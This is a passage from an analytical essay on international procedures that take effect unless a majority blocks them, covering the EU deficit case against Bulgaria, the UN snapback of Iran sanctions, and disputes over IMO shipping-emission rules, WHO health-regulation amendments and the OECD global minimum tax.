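Two facts make simple favouritism less likely. The other states the Commission spared in June (Estonia, Latvia and Slovenia) are not powerful, and neither is Lithuania, for which it decided against a procedure in November. Bulgaria's deficit was also already 4% in 2025, by the Commission's later figures, while Germany's was just inside the limit.

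Still, the Commission had enough discretion to decide either way. It expects Germany's deficit to reach 4.4% in 2027, which is not obviously temporary. Ministers had no proposal to vote on, so the reversed majority rule had no effect.

France has been under a new procedure since July 2024. In June 2026 the Commission considered that France had taken effective action, according to the European Commission's *2026 Spring Semester Package presents a roadmap for advancing economic resilience* (2026). In November it judged France's 2027 budget plan compliant and took no further step, according to EUbusiness's *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances* (2026). The procedure remains open but on hold, and the Commission will reassess it in the spring. The Commission treated seven other states under the procedure, including Austria, Belgium and Slovakia, in the same way,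 so France did not get special treatment.

### Bulgaria and the vote on 11 December

The Commission took a harder line on Bulgaria and Hungary, asking the Council to find that neither had taken effective action. Hungary has the larger forecast deficit for 2026, at 7.3% of GDP against 5% for Bulgaria. Because Hungary does not use the euro, it could lose EU funds but does not face a fine, according to Strupczewski (2026) in the Reuters report *EU-Kommission fordert im Defizitstreit Geldstrafe für Bulgarien*. Bulgaria would be the first euro state fined for overspending.

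The case against Bulgaria rests mainly on its spending. In July, the Council told it to limit net spending growth in 2026 to 4.2%. The Commission now expects 10.7%, which puts Bulgaria over its limit by 2.3% of GDP, according to Fakti.bg's *EC requests a sanction of up to €25 million for Bulgaria* (2026). It attributes the increase to public-sector wages, social payments, defence, subsidies and local investment. Bulgaria submitted a 2027 budget plan in response, but the Commission considered its measures insufficient.

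Bulgaria's finance ministry blames earlier governments and months of political deadlock. BNT's *Finance Ministry Issues Statement Following EC Recommendation to Fine Bulgaria* (2026) reports the ministry's argument that a stable majority formed only in May and that parliament passed the 2026 budget on 24 July, two weeks after the Council's recommendation. The ministry also stresses that the Commission expects the 2027 budget to help correct the deficit. It has a fair point about the time available, since more than half the year had passed before the Council made its recommendation. But timing alone probably doesn't explain an overrun of this size, and parliament passed the budget after the Council had set the limit.

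Bulgarian reports disagree about what ministers will decide on 11 December. *EC recommends a fine for Bulgaria over excessive deficit* (2026), on the news site Fakti.bg, treats the finding and the fine as one decision under the reversed vote. BNT's *European Commission Recommended that Bulgaria Be Fined for Non-Compliance* (2026) also reports that ministers will decide on the fine that day, but it quotes the economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, as saying that the Commission was recommending a finding under Article 126(8), which would then trigger the fine.

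Dombrovskis's description matches the law. On 11 December ministers will decide whether Bulgaria failed to act. They can find that it did only if at least 11 of the other 20 euro states, with at least 65% of those states' population, vote in favour. The Commission then has 20 days, until 31 December, to recommend the fine. The reversed vote applies only at this stage, and the fine stands unless a qualified majority rejects it within ten days.

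The Commission also has to wait for the new regulation. *Tsvetelina Petkova to Rumen Radev* (Fakti.bg, 2026) reports that the Commission will recommend the fine after the amendments take effect, by January 2027. The delay matters to Bulgaria because, with an economy of about €125 billion, it would face a fine of about €250 million under the old text, ten times the new maximum of €25 million. The estimate in *Brussels warns Bulgaria of fines of up to €65 million* (Fakti.bg, 2026) is higher than the new maximum because it uses a rate of 0.05% of GDP, which applies to the heavier treaty sanctions that can follow only after a formal notice.

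Germany and France could spare Bulgaria at the first vote by withholding support if one other state joined them, although Article 7 of the Fiscal Compact commits them to back the Commission. Bulgaria has little to offer them in return. The €25 million fine is less than 1% of Bulgaria's overspending this year, so it would hurt the country mainly through embarrassment and the effect on lenders.

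## 2015–2026: UN sanctions on Iran that returned unless the Security Council stopped them

The UN Security Council has restored a penalty through a reversed vote similar to the EU's, which has yet to make any state pay a fine for overspending. The Council had lifted its sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal. They returned in September 2025 because too few members voted to keep them lifted, even though Russia and China, which both hold vetoes, opposed their return. The two governments still deny that the sanctions came back, and a year later the committee that should oversee them had not met.

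### What the veto protects

The Security Council has five permanent members and ten that the General Assembly elects for two years. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a decision needs nine votes in favour. Any permanent member can veto a decision by voting against it, but not by abstaining. Permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions, such as whether to hold a meeting.

A permanent member can use its veto to protect itself. In February 2022, Russia blocked a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine, even though eleven members voted for it. A permanent member can also protect a friendly state. The United States has often vetoed resolutions critical of Israel, and Russia did the same for the Assad government in Syria. Many drafts never reach a vote because their sponsors expect a veto.

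The veto can also keep an existing penalty in force. In 1990 the Council imposed a trade embargo on Iraq with no end date. Several members later wanted to ease it, but the United States and Britain could veto any resolution to lift it, and most of it lasted until 2003. The procedure for Iran, known as snapback, relies on the veto in the same way.

### Paragraphs 11 and 12

Between 2006 and 2010 the Security Council adopted six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme. It told Iran to stop enriching uranium, restricted its arms trade and missile programme, and froze the assets of people and companies involved. In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The other parties were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU.

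Western governments risked lifting sanctions that they could never restore, because Russia or China could veto a new resolution if Iran cheated. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, was the answer to this problem. All 15 members voted for it, including Russia and China. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme*, set out the procedure, which starts in paragraph 36 of the deal and continues in paragraphs 11 and 12 of the resolution:

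1. A participant that thinks another has broken the deal takes the complaint to a joint commission of all the participants. The commission has 15 days, which it can extend by consensus, and other steps may follow.
2. If the complaint remains unresolved, the participant may notify the Security Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance".
3. Any Council member may then propose a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
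4. The Council votes within 30 days of the notice.
5. If it has not adopted the resolution, the six old resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

The participant giving notice under step 2 is the proposer, and it does not have to prove anything to the Council. Delay helps the side that wants sanctions, because under step 5 they return even if the Council never votes.

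| | Ordinary vote to impose sanctions | Vote on sanctions relief under resolution 2231 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine votes needed for | Sanctions | Relief |
| Effect of a veto | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| Side that an abstention helps | Iran | States that want sanctions |
| Result if nobody votes | No sanctions | Sanctions return |

Some diplomats said this reversed the power of the veto. Russia and China can vote for relief, but a veto is useless to them because it would only bring the sanctions back eventually. The United States, Britain and France can each end the relief with a single vote. There was a modest precedent in some of the Council's sanctions committees, which, as Sievers and Daws note, had occasionally used negative consensus to avoid paralysis.

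The procedure also had a time limit. If no state used it before 18 October 2025, resolution 2231 would expire on that date and the Council would stop considering the Iranian nuclear issue.

### The American attempt in 2020

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions on Iran. On 14 August 2020 it asked the Council to extend a UN arms embargo that was due to expire, but only the Dominican Republic joined it in voting yes. Six days later the United States notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance of its commitments under the deal.

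The United States could use the procedure only if a state that had left the deal still counted as a participant. Sievers and Daws had raised this question in January, when the former US national security adviser John Bolton was already arguing that Washington could use the procedure and European governments disagreed. The United States argued that resolution 2231 named it as a participant and that nobody had amended the resolution. Opponents pointed out that the White House itself had announced in 2018 that the United States was ceasing to participate.

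Thirteen of the 15 members rejected the notice. They could not safely put the matter to a vote, since the United States would have vetoed a resolution to continue the relief and then declared the sanctions restored, so they treated the notice as if it did not exist. Nobody proposed a resolution, and Indonesia, which held the presidency in August, said it could take no further action because members disagreed. The United States announced in September that the sanctions were back. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, declined to act on the announcement because it was uncertain whether they were, and almost every government ignored it. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

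The American reading was arguable, but the case against it was stronger, because a state that has publicly renounced a deal has a weak claim to a participant's rights. No state could veto the return of sanctions, yet the American attempt to restore them failed because most Council members, the Council's president and the UN Secretariat refused to recognise the United States as a participant. This gave Russia and China a defence they could try in 2025, but by then most members no longer sided with them.

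### Thirty days in 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. They had little time left, because a notice given after about 18 September would have run past the expiry date. Russia was also due to take over the Council's presidency in October.

The three governments had strong evidence that Iran had broken the deal, which allowed it about 203 kg of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67%. They put the stockpile at more than 8,400 kg, according to *Iran* (2025), a briefing from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council. Some of the uranium was enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, and inspectors could not locate that material after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June.

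The three European governments offered to extend the deadline if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for the stockpile and resumed talks with the United States. Iran signed an arrangement on inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Cairo on 9 September, so the notice may have produced a concession. But the arrangement set no dates for access to the bombed sites, and the Europeans considered it insufficient.

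South Korea, as Council president, introduced a resolution on 8 September to continue sanctions relief, after ten days had passed without another member doing so. The Council rejected it on 19 September, with only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia in favour, nine members against and two abstaining, according to Mishra in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*.

The resolution was five votes short, so it would have failed even if no state had held a veto. But the outcome still depended on the Council having to vote to continue sanctions relief rather than to impose sanctions. If it had voted on imposing sanctions and every member had taken the same side, the nine states that opposed relief would have provided just enough votes to pass the resolution, but Russia and China would have vetoed it.

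Russia and China proposed their own resolution to extend the deal and resolution 2231 by six months, to April 2026, which they said would leave time for diplomacy. Russia had circulated a first version on 24 August, before the Europeans gave notice, but the two governments did not ask for a vote until 25 September. France objected that Iran had not offered enough in return. On 26 September the proposal failed by the same margin, 4 to 9, with the same two abstentions. UN Press' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* quotes the Russian representative's response: "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback."

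The 30 days ended at midnight GMT on 27 September, when it was still evening in New York, so accounts give the date as either the 27th or the 28th. This time the Secretariat notified all UN members that the old resolutions applied again, and it restored the sanctions list and the committee's website. Davenport (2025), in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, reports that Iran called this unlawful and said it would suspend the Cairo arrangement.

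### The dispute over whether the sanctions returned

China, Iran and Russia make three main arguments. These arguments and the European replies appear in the United Nations secretary-general's report *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025).

They argue first that the Europeans had lost the right to give notice by breaking the deal themselves. France, Germany and the United Kingdom had kept some national sanctions that they were supposed to lift, and had sided with the United States after it left the deal. Russia says that using a procedure without having met one's own obligations contradicts basic principles of international law. The International Court of Justice relied on a version of this principle in 1971, when it advised that South Africa had lost its right to administer Namibia.

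Britain replies that paragraph 11 requires only a notice from a participant that believes there has been significant non-performance. The paragraph sets no condition about that participant's own compliance. France also denies ever violating the deal.

Their second argument concerns the steps before the notice. Russia says the joint commission never decided to open the dispute procedure, and the participants never agreed that the Europeans had opened it. The three governments answer that they opened it on 14 January 2020 and that the EU, as coordinator of the deal, confirmed this the same day. Paragraph 36 supports them on how a dispute starts, because it lets a single participant refer a complaint. It is less clear whether they completed the process, because the participants extended the time limit indefinitely in 2020 and the dispute never formally ended. But the deal calls for a complaining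 state to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the process, which the Europeans could do after five years without a settlement.

The third argument is that all of resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, including any power to discuss Iran's programme under it. Iran repeated this argument on 2 December 2026 in a letter rejecting the secretary-general's latest report, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231*.

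This argument depends on the other two. Paragraph 8 of the resolution sets the expiry date. Under paragraph 12, the return of the sanctions ends the measures in several paragraphs, including paragraph 8. If the European notice was valid, the expiry clause stopped applying three weeks before it was due to take effect. If the notice was invalid, the sanctions never returned and the expiry date makes no difference to them.

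China has also said that the Council never reached a consensus on snapback. That is true, but the procedure does not require consensus and was designed to work without Russian and Chinese agreement.

The Europeans have the better case on the text. The most serious argument against them concerns their own conduct, but any participant would have struggled to use snapback if it first had to prove that it had kept its own commitments. No court has ruled on this. The Secretariat's view matters in practice, but Russia and China do not accept that it settles the legal question.

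### Sanctions without a committee

The restored sanctions came with a committee of all 15 Council members, named after resolution 1737 of 2006, and a panel of experts to investigate violations. The procedure formally restored both, but they could not work until members agreed on a chair and on the experts. The rule that sanctions returned unless the Council stopped them did not apply to these appointments.

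Sanctions committees traditionally decide by consensus, so Russia and China could block this one much as the United States had blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals court. They rejected eight candidates the Secretariat had proposed in April 2026 for the panel. By September, the committee had not met in the year since its restoration, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*.

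In June 2026, the Council had to vote on whether to hear a report on the committee's work because Russia objected that the committee had no legal basis. UN Press' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* records that members voted 11 to 2 to hear it, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. Several speakers then regretted that the committee could not operate normally, and Liberia proposed that the Secretariat report on the sanctions in the meantime.

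Three months later the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for a year. Unlike the committee, the panel had a fixed term and needed a positive vote to continue. The draft received 11 votes in favour, but Russia and China vetoed it on 17 September, as reported in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026).

| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstained | Result |
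|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue sanctions relief, 19 September 2025 | 4 | 9 | 2 | Sanctions returned |
| Extend the deal by six months, 26 September 2025 | 4 | 9 | 2 | No extension |
| Hold a meeting on the committee, June 2026 | 11 | 2 | 2 | Meeting held |
| Extend the expert panel, 17 September 2026 | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed |

The last two votes were identical, but the veto applied only to the second. If resolution 2231 had kept the panel in place until the Council voted to abolish it, Russia and China would have needed nine votes to do so. Appointing the experts would still have required their agreement, so this provision alone would not have saved the panel.

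Jennifer Locetta, representing the United States, said the experts would have exposed prohibited military cooperation between Iran and its partners. Britain accused Russia of getting attack drones from Iran for its war in Ukraine. The restored resolutions forbid states from buying arms from Iran, so Russia has its own reason to keep investigators away. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of a similar panel on North Korea, which, according to the British ambassador, was also supplying Russia with weapons.

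Britain stresses that the veto did not change the sanctions and that they still bind every UN member. This is correct if snapback was valid, and it matters in countries that accept the sanctions. The EU, for example, restored its own matching measures within days. But two large countries that trade with Iran say there are no UN sanctions to apply. The committee also cannot add names to the list or question a government about a suspicious shipment.

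Security Council members normally agree each year on who will chair all their committees and working groups, but in 2026 the dispute over the Iran committee prevented a deal on any of them. In August this became the longest such delay since the practice began in 1979, according to *UN director warns of record institutional impasse in Security Council* (Gungor, 2026). One result is a backlog of reports on children in armed conflict. Pakistan has suggested dealing with the Iran committee separately so that the others can get their chairs. That would limit the damage, but it would also take pressure off Russia and China to compromise.

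The sanctions have not brought Iran back into compliance either, but war makes their effect hard to judge. The United States and Israel began a second round of strikes in February 2026. After that, the IAEA could inspect only the Bushehr power plant, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). A ceasefire in June soon broke down. In September the agency's board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Security Council, its first such referral in 20 years. At the time, Council members were still arguing about whether Iran was on their agenda.

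### No penalty for leaving

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told the Council in September 2025 that the crisis was the direct result of the American withdrawal in 2018. Iran kept to the limits at first after the withdrawal, then began to exceed them in 2019. Regardless of Iran's later conduct, resolution 2231 treated the two governments very differently.

Paragraph 12 can bring back only the six resolutions on Iran. Any participant, formally including Iran, could notify the Council of a breach by any other. But if Iran had complained about the United States in 2018, the procedure could only have continued Iran's sanctions relief or restored the sanctions on Iran, with no penalty for the United States in either case.

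Paragraph 36 of the deal did give Iran another remedy, because it let a participant with an unresolved complaint stop performing some or all of its own commitments. Iran says it used this remedy. But its main commitment was to limit its nuclear programme, so using the remedy meant enriching more uranium, which gave the Europeans their grounds for snapback. The Europeans could reasonably reply that no complaint about trade justified enrichment to 60%.

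Iran also sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 2018, under a 1955 friendship treaty. In October the court ordered the United States to let food, medicine and certain aircraft parts through its sanctions. The United States announced the same day that it would end the treaty.

By leaving the deal, the United States lost its claim to be a participant, so it could not bring back the UN sanctions in 2020. Three allies that had stayed in the deal brought them back in 2025, and the United States voted with them.

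The Council had reasons to single out Iran. It had spent nine years trying to stop Iran's nuclear work, whereas the other participants had mostly promised to lift sanctions. The Council could also have drafted a penalty for the United States. If a reversed vote had covered American breaches, Russia or China could have kept the penalty in force with a single veto, as the United States, Britain and France could against Iran. But the United States could have vetoed resolution 2231 itself, so adopting such a penalty in 2015 would have required it to vote in favor or abstain.

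## 2025–2026: Disputes over shipping, health and tax rules that apply unless a state refuses

Snapback restored old penalties on a single country, but governments have used a similar default for much longer to bring new rules into force for everyone, mostly in technical fields that attract little attention. In 2025 the United States fought three broadly similar arrangements, covering ships' emissions, disease outbreaks and the taxation of large companies. It opted out of the health rules, which went ahead without it. Opting out of the shipping and tax rules would have gained it little, so it threatened the other governments and won a postponement of the shipping rules and an exemption from the tax rules.

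### Aviation, health and shipping since 1944

The oldest procedure comes from the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization. The organisation's Council, an elected group of member states, adopts technical standards by a two-thirds vote. Under Article 90, a standard takes effect within three months, or after a longer period that the Council chooses, unless a majority of all member states (97 of 193) disapprove. A state that cannot or will not comply with a standard can declare a difference from it, but other states may then turn away aircraft or crews that fall below the standard. No state can declare a difference for flights over the high seas.

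The World Health Organization (WHO) has a simpler rule in its 1946 constitution. Its assembly, where each member has one vote, can adopt regulations by a simple majority on matters such as quarantine. The regulations bind every member that does not reject them or file a reservation in time.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, relies on tacit acceptance. Parties to MARPOL, the 1973 treaty on pollution from ships, can amend its technical annexes by a two-thirds vote. They then have at least ten months to object, and any party that doesn't is counted as having accepted the amendment.

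| | Vote to adopt a rule | Objections that stop it for everyone | What one state can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation standards | Two-thirds of the Council | A majority of member states | Declare a difference |
| WHO regulations | Majority of members voting | None | Reject the rule or file a reservation |
| MARPOL annexes | Two-thirds of parties voting | One-third of parties, or parties with half the world's tonnage | Decline the amendment |

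Governments accepted these procedures mainly because the alternative was slow. Under the 1960 treaty on safety at sea, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. The parties adopted several sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances. Health officials had a similar problem with the quarantine treaties that preceded WHO, because each bound a different group of countries. Aviation needed common rules even more urgently, since pilots cannot learn new signals for every country they enter.

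It also helped that the rules required little of states and let them refuse. Most covered matters such as radio procedures, lifeboats and vaccination certificates, which Downs and colleagues would call shallow commitments. The tonnage threshold gave states with large fleets extra protection, but it gives the United States almost none today because American-registered ships make up less than 1% of world tonnage. Liberia and Panama, where many foreign owners register their ships, together have roughly 30%.

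### A charge on ships' emissions

In April 2025 IMO members approved a draft amendment to MARPOL called the Net-Zero Framework. It would set two limits on the greenhouse gases a large ship emits per unit of energy, and both would tighten every year. A ship that exceeded the limits would pay $100 or $380 for each excess tonne, depending on how far over it was. The money would go into a fund for cleaner shipping, with help for developing countries. Schuler (2025), in *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*, put the expected revenue at up to $15 billion a year from 2030.

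The April vote was 63 to 16, well above the two-thirds needed for formal adoption in October. Once adopted, the framework would have been very hard to stop under tacit acceptance, because opponents would have needed objections from 36 of the 108 parties to the MARPOL annex on air pollution, or from parties with half the world's shipping tonnage.

The United States could have declined the amendment, but that would have helped little. MARPOL bars its parties from treating ships of states not bound by its rules more favourably than their own, so an American ship would still have faced the charge in foreign ports. And most of what Americans import by sea arrives on foreign ships. The United States could therefore avoid the cost only by preventing the amendment's adoption.

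The US government threatened the other countries voting on the framework. On 12 August, four members of the US cabinet warned in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* (2025) that Washington would "not hesitate to retaliate" if the framework passed. AFP's *US threatens to sanction nations that back shipping carbon tax* (2025) reported that on 10 October, a week before the vote, the administration threatened sanctions and other penalties against any country that supported the framework. The measures included extra port fees, visa restrictions on ships' crews and sanctions on individual officials. Schuler writes that the threats fell especially on developing countries and those most exposed to climate change.

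According to Schuler's sources, the United States and Saudi Arabia also tried to replace tacit acceptance with explicit acceptance. When MARPOL's parties adopt an amendment, they can decide that it will take effect only once two-thirds of them, with at least half the world's tonnage, have formally accepted it. With 108 parties, that means 72 acceptances, so 37 governments could have stopped the framework by doing nothing, whereas under tacit acceptance 36 would have had to object openly. Explicit acceptance would have helped the United States because governments that were slow or afraid to act would have had the same effect as those that objected.

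Singapore suggested a one-year delay, and Saudi Arabia called a vote on it. The motion to adjourn needed only a simple majority and passed on 17 October by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, so members did not vote on adoption or explicit acceptance. Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reports that some states that had backed the framework in April voted to adjourn. The motion let them abandon the framework, at least for now, without voting against it.

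Adoption would probably have failed as well. *IMO* (Atchison, 2025), an article for the Ammonia Energy Association, reports that it became clear during the week that neither supporters nor opponents had a winning majority. The threats were probably a large part of the reason, given how much support the framework had lost in six months. But some of its supporters had been lukewarm from the start. Vanuatu's climate minister said his country had come to London in "reluctant support" of a measure he considered too weak.

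### The American objections to the charge

The US government calls the framework a carbon tax on Americans, imposed by an unaccountable UN body. It says the standards would require expensive fuels that are in short supply, and would shut out liquefied natural gas and biofuels, where American industry leads. It also argues that China would benefit and that consumers would face higher transport and energy prices. In the Washington Examiner's *Come and tax it*, the sponsor of a bill called the UNtaxed Act also objects on grounds of consent. The bill states that the Senate must approve before any UN body can impose taxes or penalties on US citizens or companies.

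The Senate approved the MARPOL annex on air pollution in 2006, including its tacit acceptance procedure. The United States and Canada later used that procedure to create a zone along their coasts where all ships, including foreign ones, must burn cleaner fuel. This makes it hard to argue that the procedure itself violates American sovereignty. The objection to the charge is stronger, because paying into an international fund is a different kind of obligation from meeting a fuel standard, and senators probably did not have such a charge in mind in 2006.

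The objection about cost is harder to dismiss, since the charge is meant to make dirty fuel more expensive. But many of the companies that would pay it first still want a global rule. The International Chamber of Shipping said it was disappointed by the delay because shipowners need certainty before they invest. In cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt*, the German shipowners' association warns of distorted competition, because ships in European trade already face similar rules.

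None of these arguments justifies threatening other governments. The United States objected to rules it had not consented to, but it punished or threatened to punish other countries for consenting to them.

### A new text in December 2026

The United States asked the IMO in March 2026 to drop the framework, according to the National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework*. Members did not drop it at their spring meeting. Researchers at University College London, cited in Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*, counted 59 countries in favour of keeping the framework as the basis for talks and 51 that wanted to reopen it. Since October, five countries had switched back to the framework and ten had moved from abstention to support, while only two had gone the other way.

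The two sides drew opposite conclusions from that meeting. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback*, reports that most delegations still treated the framework as the central text. The US State Department said support was eroding because members had agreed to examine other proposals too. It also pointed out that its partners, including Liberia and Panama, registered a significant share of the world's ships. The count favoured the framework's supporters by 59 to 51, but that is only 54%, well short of two-thirds. Later events were closer to the American account.

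Members were due to resume the adjourned session on 4 December 2026, but decided at the start of that week not to. They agreed instead on an outline for a replacement, which is weaker in several ways, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). It starts with one emissions limit instead of two and leaves the level undecided. It would also let shipping companies invest in decarbonisation projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. A group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed this option.

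The new rules would enter into force in 2029 at the earliest, with compliance from January 2030. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that talks in April 2027 will deal with the new text and not return to the old framework. Tonga has objected that the outline only postpones the main disagreements. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* reports that the United States still rejects any compulsory charge and proposes a voluntary reward scheme. Tuvalu's minister Simon Kofe said in WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* that his country may take the matter to the International Court of Justice.

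Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, defended the decision not to force a vote, saying that a divided membership would have struggled with the work that follows adoption, such as guidelines and certification. He has a point, particularly about the flag states, which inspect and certify the ships on their registers. Liberia and Panama could also have used the tonnage threshold to block the framework after its adoption if they had persuaded a few other large registries to object. But waiting for broad unity gives the United States and Saudi Arabia much the same power as a veto.

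### The health amendments

The International Health Regulations set out what governments and WHO should do about outbreaks that may cross borders. On 1 June 2024 the WHO assembly amended them by consensus, with the Biden administration's support. The amendments created a new alert level, the pandemic emergency, and added commitments on fair access to medical products. WHO formally notified governments that September, which gave most of them until 19 July 2025 to refuse.

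By then the Trump administration had announced that the United States would leave WHO, which it did in January 2026. HHS, the US health department, and the State Department said in a joint statement that the amendments would become binding on the United States despite its withdrawal. HHS sent the rejection on 18 July, one day before the deadline. 9colonne's *USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations* reports that Italy also refused.

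The department argued that WHO had developed the amendments without enough public input and that their vague wording would let the organization influence American health policy. It feared that provisions on public information could stifle scientific debate and complained that the amendments did too little about political pressure on WHO, especially from China. It also said the amendments would force countries to adopt digital health documents. HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) goes further, warning that WHO could order global lockdowns.

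WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that the organisation cannot impose lockdowns. The text of the regulations supports him, since it defines WHO's emergency recommendations as non-binding advice and recognises each state's sovereign right to make its own health laws. The amended version also accepts health documents on paper. The complaint about China is more reasonable, because WHO still depends heavily on what the affected government chooses to tell it.

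But the refusal was valid even if the United States was wrong about the text, because the WHO constitution lets a state refuse for any reason. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for the countries that had not refused. The older regulations, including their duty to report serious outbreaks, still applied to the United States.

The procedure worked as intended, and the other governments kept their rules. But the new commitments on access to vaccines and medicines are less useful to them without a country that develops and makes so many of these products. The deadline also gave a new administration a chance to reverse what an earlier one had negotiated, which would have been harder with a treaty already ratified.

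### A tax that other countries collect

More than 130 governments agreed to the global minimum tax in 2021, in talks hosted by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Large multinational companies are supposed to pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country where they operate. No government has to adopt the tax, so it does not strictly apply by default. But participating governments agreed to accept the rules when others apply them, according to the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026). If one country fails to collect the tax, others have the right to collect it instead.

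GGI's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026) describes the order:

1. The country where the profit arises can charge a domestic top-up tax that brings the rate to 15%.
2. If it does not, the parent company's home country can collect the difference.
3. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect it. This is the backstop, formally the undertaxed profits rule.

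Suppose an American group earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. Ignoring a deduction for local staff and assets, the top-up to the 15% minimum is $10 million. If neither that country nor the United States collects it, the countries that apply the backstop divide it according to their shares of the group's employees, equipment and property. A country that refuses to collect the top-up therefore gives up the revenue without saving its companies any tax. By August 2026 more than 60 countries had adopted the minimum tax.

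The Biden administration had supported the 2021 agreement, but Congress never passed the necessary law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included section 899. IBFD, a tax research organisation, explains that this section would have added surcharges for investors from countries whose taxes the United States considered discriminatory. Those taxes included the backstop. In the House version, the investors' tax rates would have risen by 5 percentage points a year, up to 20 points.

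The other members of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, gave way within weeks. In their joint statement of 28 June, G7 (2025), they accepted that US groups would be "fully" excluded from the second and third steps, for both domestic and foreign profits. They called the removal of section 899 "crucial" to this understanding, and Congress took the provision out. In January 2026 the wider group, by then 147 countries and jurisdictions, agreed to the exemption. The exemption applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, according to EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026).

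The agreement exempts groups from any country with suitable minimum taxes on both domestic and foreign profits, without naming the United States as the beneficiary. Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* reports that the country must have enacted those taxes before 2026, although the OECD says members will consider further requests in 2027 and 2028. Only the American system qualified at first, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *What a relief*.

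### Whose profits are they?

In *Treasury Secures Agreement to Exempt U.S.-Headquartered Companies from Biden Global Tax Plan*, U.S. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent presents the exemption as a defence of national sovereignty, under which the United States decides how to tax American companies worldwide and other countries tax the business done on their own territory. Bessent also stresses that the deal protects the American tax credit for research. That credit can push a company's US tax rate below 15%, and the backstop would then have let foreign governments tax the company's profits earned inside the United States.

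The American Free Chamber of Commerce, a business group, makes a related argument against Belgium's version of the backstop. It objects that a Belgian subsidiary could owe tax on the profits of a sister company that it does not own or control and whose money it will never receive. Mondaq's *Belgian Constitutional Court Allows Landmark UTPR Case (Pillar Two) To Continue*, an article by the group's lawyers, reports that in September 2026 the court found that the group still had an interest in a ruling despite the exemption, partly because Belgium had not yet put the exemption into law. The EU's Court of Justice can now consider whether the backstop is lawful.

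Defenders of the backstop reply that without it, a country can attract headquarters by refusing to take part. They also doubt that the American system is equivalent. That system pools a company's foreign profits, so high taxes in one country can offset very low taxes in another, whereas the global rules apply country by country. Critics cited by the tax news site RegFollower say the deal favours powerful multinationals and will cost governments billions in revenue.

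The US argument is strong for profits earned at home and much weaker for profits booked in tax havens. The 2026 agreement includes a narrower exemption that protects only domestic profits and is available to countries with a suitable domestic tax but no worldwide one. This exemption would have resolved the complaint about the research credit. The United States got the wider exemption, probably more because of the threat of section 899 than because of the quality of its minimum taxes.

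The Bloomberg Government opinion article *US’ Global Minimum Tax Carveout Is an Illusion of Sovereignty* (2026) argues that the deal also limits Congress. American companies stay exempt only while US law meets the agreed conditions, so a future Congress could put the exemption at risk by cutting these taxes deeply. The deal does limit Congress in this way, though the administration chose to accept that.

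The members have promised to review the exemption by 2029 and to act against any "substantial" risks the review reveals. But the exemption has no end date, and because the members decide by consensus, the United States could block its removal.

### Opting out and threatening others

All three designs work well when a government does nothing. The health and shipping rules still bind it, and if it never adopts the minimum tax, other countries can collect the money. The designs differ in what happens when a powerful state openly refuses.

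| | If the state formally refuses | Threats against other governments |
|---|---|---|
| Health amendments | The state is exempt, and the rules bind the others | The United States did not need them |
| Shipping charge | Its ships still pay in foreign ports | Adoption postponed, then a weaker text |
| Minimum tax | Other countries collect the tax | US groups exempt from the second and third steps |

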